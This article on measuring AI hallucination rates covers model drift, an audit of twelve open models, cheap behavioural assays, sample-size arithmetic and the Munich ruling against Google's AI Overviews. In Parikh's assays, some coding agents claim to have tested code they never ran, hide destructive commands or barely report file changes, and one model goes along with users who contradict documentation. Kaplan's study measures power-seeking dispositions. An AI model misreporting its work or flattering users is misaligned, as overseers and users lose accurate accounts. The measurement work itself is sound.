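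Google has produced public benchmarks, including SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Grounding, that let others compare its models with competitors'. It has been less specific about the accuracy of AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. In *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, a June 2026 news report, a spokesperson says the company invests heavily to ensure "the vast majority of answers" are accurate, which could mean an error rate of 1% or 10%. VentureBeat reports that Google also withdrew a model, Gemma 3, after it invented false information about a lawmaker.

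Outsiders can check only some of this. Artificial Analysis can put its own questions to any commercial model, and Queen and Zou could retest old findings, but neither has access to a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, so usually only the developer can calculate the hallucination rate that users experience. Developers also rely on their own models to grade answers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, criticises Anthropic for this, arguing that most of that model's system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude. An outside auditor could check whether the grading is too lenient by regrading a few hundred randomly chosen answers by hand.

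### Models that change behind the same name

A measured hallucination rate can go out of date without any announcement. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it delivers it, for example by running it on different software. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

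Some model names, such as "chat-latest" in OpenAI's API, are designed to refer to different models over time. Programmers could use GPT-5.5 Instant under that name. Even a name with a version number can be ambiguous. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has kept the July version. Anyone who reports a result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" needs to add the month and the product.

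The PDF edition of the card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, shows how much a model can change under one name. On difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, the share of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses that broke OpenAI's rules fell from 8.7% in the version released in May to 4.1% after an update that month and 3.3% after a June update. An update could also make a model worse at something the developer didn't test.

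The best-known study of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither did much to work out the answer. They also pointed out that the study marked some of the June model's code as unusable because the model had added formatting around it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later included composite numbers, and on the revised test accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

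The objection is right about ability, but GPT-4's behaviour did change. A program that ran its code automatically could have stopped working in June even if the code was as good as before. A hallucination test with only false premises would have the same flaw as the all-prime test, so Dasu and colleagues added solvable requests to theirs.

### An audit of twelve open models

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested whether scores carry over between generations of open models, whose weights outsiders can download and keep. They gave five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety to three successive generations from each of four model families, using three versions of the prompt and 200 questions per test. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. In a simulation where the models' true scores never changed, the average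 change was 2.2 points.

Newer wasn't reliably better, since 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. The test closest to hallucination was TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Family | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 41.8 | 39.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen | 42.5 | 51.3 | 24.7 |
| Mistral | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
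| Gemma | 44.8 | 35.2 | 29.7 |

The average step lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, but this is mostly due to Qwen and Gemma. Mistral hardly changed, and Yi improved overall.

Qwen's fall of 26.6 points in one generation may also reflect the test as much as the model. Fan, Li and colleagues limited every response to 64 tokens. One of their three prompts asked the model to explain its reasoning, and they took the last option letter it wrote as its answer. A model that explained at length could reach the limit before giving its answer, and a letter from the middle of its explanation would be scored instead. A tester could check this by allowing longer responses.

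The models had at most 12 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form, so the 8-point figure doesn't apply to commercial chatbots. The audit does support attaching a date and an exact version to every score and measuring again when a new version comes out. A new version doesn't always behave differently, though. *Auditing a Moving Target* cites a study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases on 18 kinds of management decision.

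### Cheap tests and precise ones

Repeating a test on every release is practical only if it's affordable. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) sends identical prompts to dozens of models from competing companies. The tests that need only a chatbot's reply cost a median of three cents per model, and those of programming agents cost about two dollars per configuration.

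Ongoing measurement takes few resources because each behaviour is marked in the simplest way available. If the prompt allows only "yes" or "no", a few lines of code can mark the answer. For open-ended replies, a person lists the behaviours to look for, and LLM judges apply the list after being checked against human labels. For agents, the software records what the agent did and compares this with what the agent reported.

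That last method can catch an agent that claims to have tested code it never ran. Parikh counts such claims together with two other failures, hiding a destructive command and barely reporting a change to the files. Google's Gemini CLI committed at least one of these failures in 5 of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2, while most configurations never did.

The software the model ran in also seemed to matter. When a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without comment in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. With so few replies, chance could plausibly explain the difference. Small tests are useful for spotting a possible change, which a larger test can then confirm.

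*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) examines how large a change has to be before a test can detect it. The method starts with a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice. Any difference between the two runs is noise. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or power for itself, two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point difference between two versions would mean very little.

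Kaplan also created drift deliberately by training Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model gave the desired answer 30 points less often than a version trained only on good advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the difference shrank to about 1 point. The experiment measured self-interest rather than hallucination. But ChatGPT users can also choose how much effort the model puts into an answer, so a hallucination test run only at the highest setting could miss a problem that affects people using the lowest.

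He argues that a judge's biases do little harm in a before-and-after comparison, since they affect both versions and cancel out. That holds only if the judge recognises both versions' mistakes equally well.

### How many answers does a test need?

Suppose a model hallucinates in 2% of its answers, and its developer wants to know if an update has raised this to 3%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For rates p₁ and p₂, each version must answer about this many questions:

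n = 2.8² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which sets the chance of detection. Kaplan uses the same rule when he defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors. Here:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

At these rates, the old version would give about 76 hallucinated answers and the new one about 115. The required number rises steeply as hallucinations become rarer:

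| Change in the hallucination rate | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 290 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% to 0.3% | 39,000 |

All three changes raise the number of false answers by half. As models improve, developers need much larger tests to detect an increase of that size. A test with 1,000 questions could reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the new rate were at least about 4.2%.

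A perfect score also doesn't show that a model never fabricates. A model that fabricates in 1% of its answers has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of giving 300 answers with no fabrications. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 300 answers therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take around 3,000 answers with no fabrications.

These calculations assume that every answer is independent and that the judge makes no mistakes. Three practical details change the numbers:

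- Asking both versions the same questions usually helps. If half of the questions that the old version got wrong also defeat the new one, about 2,350 questions are enough to detect the rise from 2% to 3%.
- Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3 between them, a tester needs about 2.2 times as many claims, or roughly 8,400 from each version.
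- A judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity blurs the difference, because it would report about 4.7% and 5.6% instead of 2% and 3%. Detecting the change then takes about 10,200 answers from each version.

Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. A developer that compares two identical models on 20 independent tests, each at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The usual remedy is to retest any surprising result with new questions before acting on it, which is another reason to keep some questions in reserve.

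### Official guidance and the Munich ruling

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024. NIST uses "confabulation" much more broadly than Kim and colleagues do, to mean any confidently stated false content, including answers that contradict the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. NIST advises organisations not to judge a system from narrow or anecdotal tests, and to verify the sources and citations in its output both before release and during use. The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum hallucination rate.

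Courts can find a single false statement unlawful, whatever the overall error rate. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publisher's name and the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview answered "yes" and described the company as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and frequently changing its name. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated businesses. The source it cited, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publisher.

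The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February, first by email and then, at Google's request, through its online form. They said a search on 10 February still produced similar text. Google replied on 24 February, asking for more information. Later overviews included a statement that the publisher should not be confused with the dubious business.

On 28 May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It ruled that an AI Overview is Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's statements, so the legal protections for search engines and hosting companies don't apply. Google responded that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, as The Decoder reports in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's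 own words*. But the court had found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other businesses.

Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a statement's author isn't excused because readers can disprove it. They added that nothing in the overview indicated it might be unreliable, and that it would be of little use if people had to check every link themselves.

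LG München I held that Google could compare an overview with the pages it draws on, without contacting their owners, and that it had failed to do so even after the complaints. HalluHard's judge does the same check when it tests whether a cited source supports a claim. The ruling doesn't require Google to publish a hallucination rate or run a particular test. But a company that wants to avoid such an order would need to check disputed answers quickly, fix them, and rerun the same searches to confirm that the claims are gone.

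Legal scholars are mainly interested in the court's reasoning. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. The decision is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Google has said it will appeal, so other courts may not follow it.

### Does constant testing encourage tuning to the test?

A developer that runs the same test on every candidate model and releases the top scorer will gradually select for whatever the test rewards, even if nobody trains on the questions. Training on them makes the problem worse. Parikh acknowledges that his public prompts can end up in training data and recommends adding new ones alongside them.

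A hidden set of questions can reveal whether a model's progress is specific to the public test. If errors on the public questions fall from 10% to 2% while errors on similar hidden questions fall only from 10% to 9%, most of the progress is specific to the test. Developers sometimes need this safeguard for their own scores. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the model on a reshuffled version of the public questions from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. The reported score came from a separate, semi-private set, which makes it more credible, though training on similar puzzles may still have given the model an advantage.

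Feeding failures back into the tests can also exaggerate a newer model's improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%. On a test containing only the old model's errors, the old model would get everything wrong and the new one would get about 90% right, although neither is better overall. The conversations that ChatGPT users flagged may have some of this bias, because they come from the failures of earlier models. OpenAI's other two sets of prompts are a useful check, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about as much on those.

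Scoring rules can also limit the benefit of tuning. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical tests, tends to reward long answers because they are more likely to include something the marking scheme asks for. OpenAI deducts points for length to correct for this. On the professional version, the deduction is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, which lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0. A hallucination test could need the opposite correction, since a model can reduce its false claims by saying less.

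If the tests stopped, developers would still have an incentive to tune because they would still compete on the remaining public benchmarks. But when a company keeps its test questions secret, nobody outside it can check the scores. An independent organisation can avoid much of this problem by holding the hidden questions, as Artificial Analysis already does with most of the AA-Omniscience questions. Real conversations are harder to hand over because they contain personal information, so an outside auditor would probably have to examine them on the developer's own systems.
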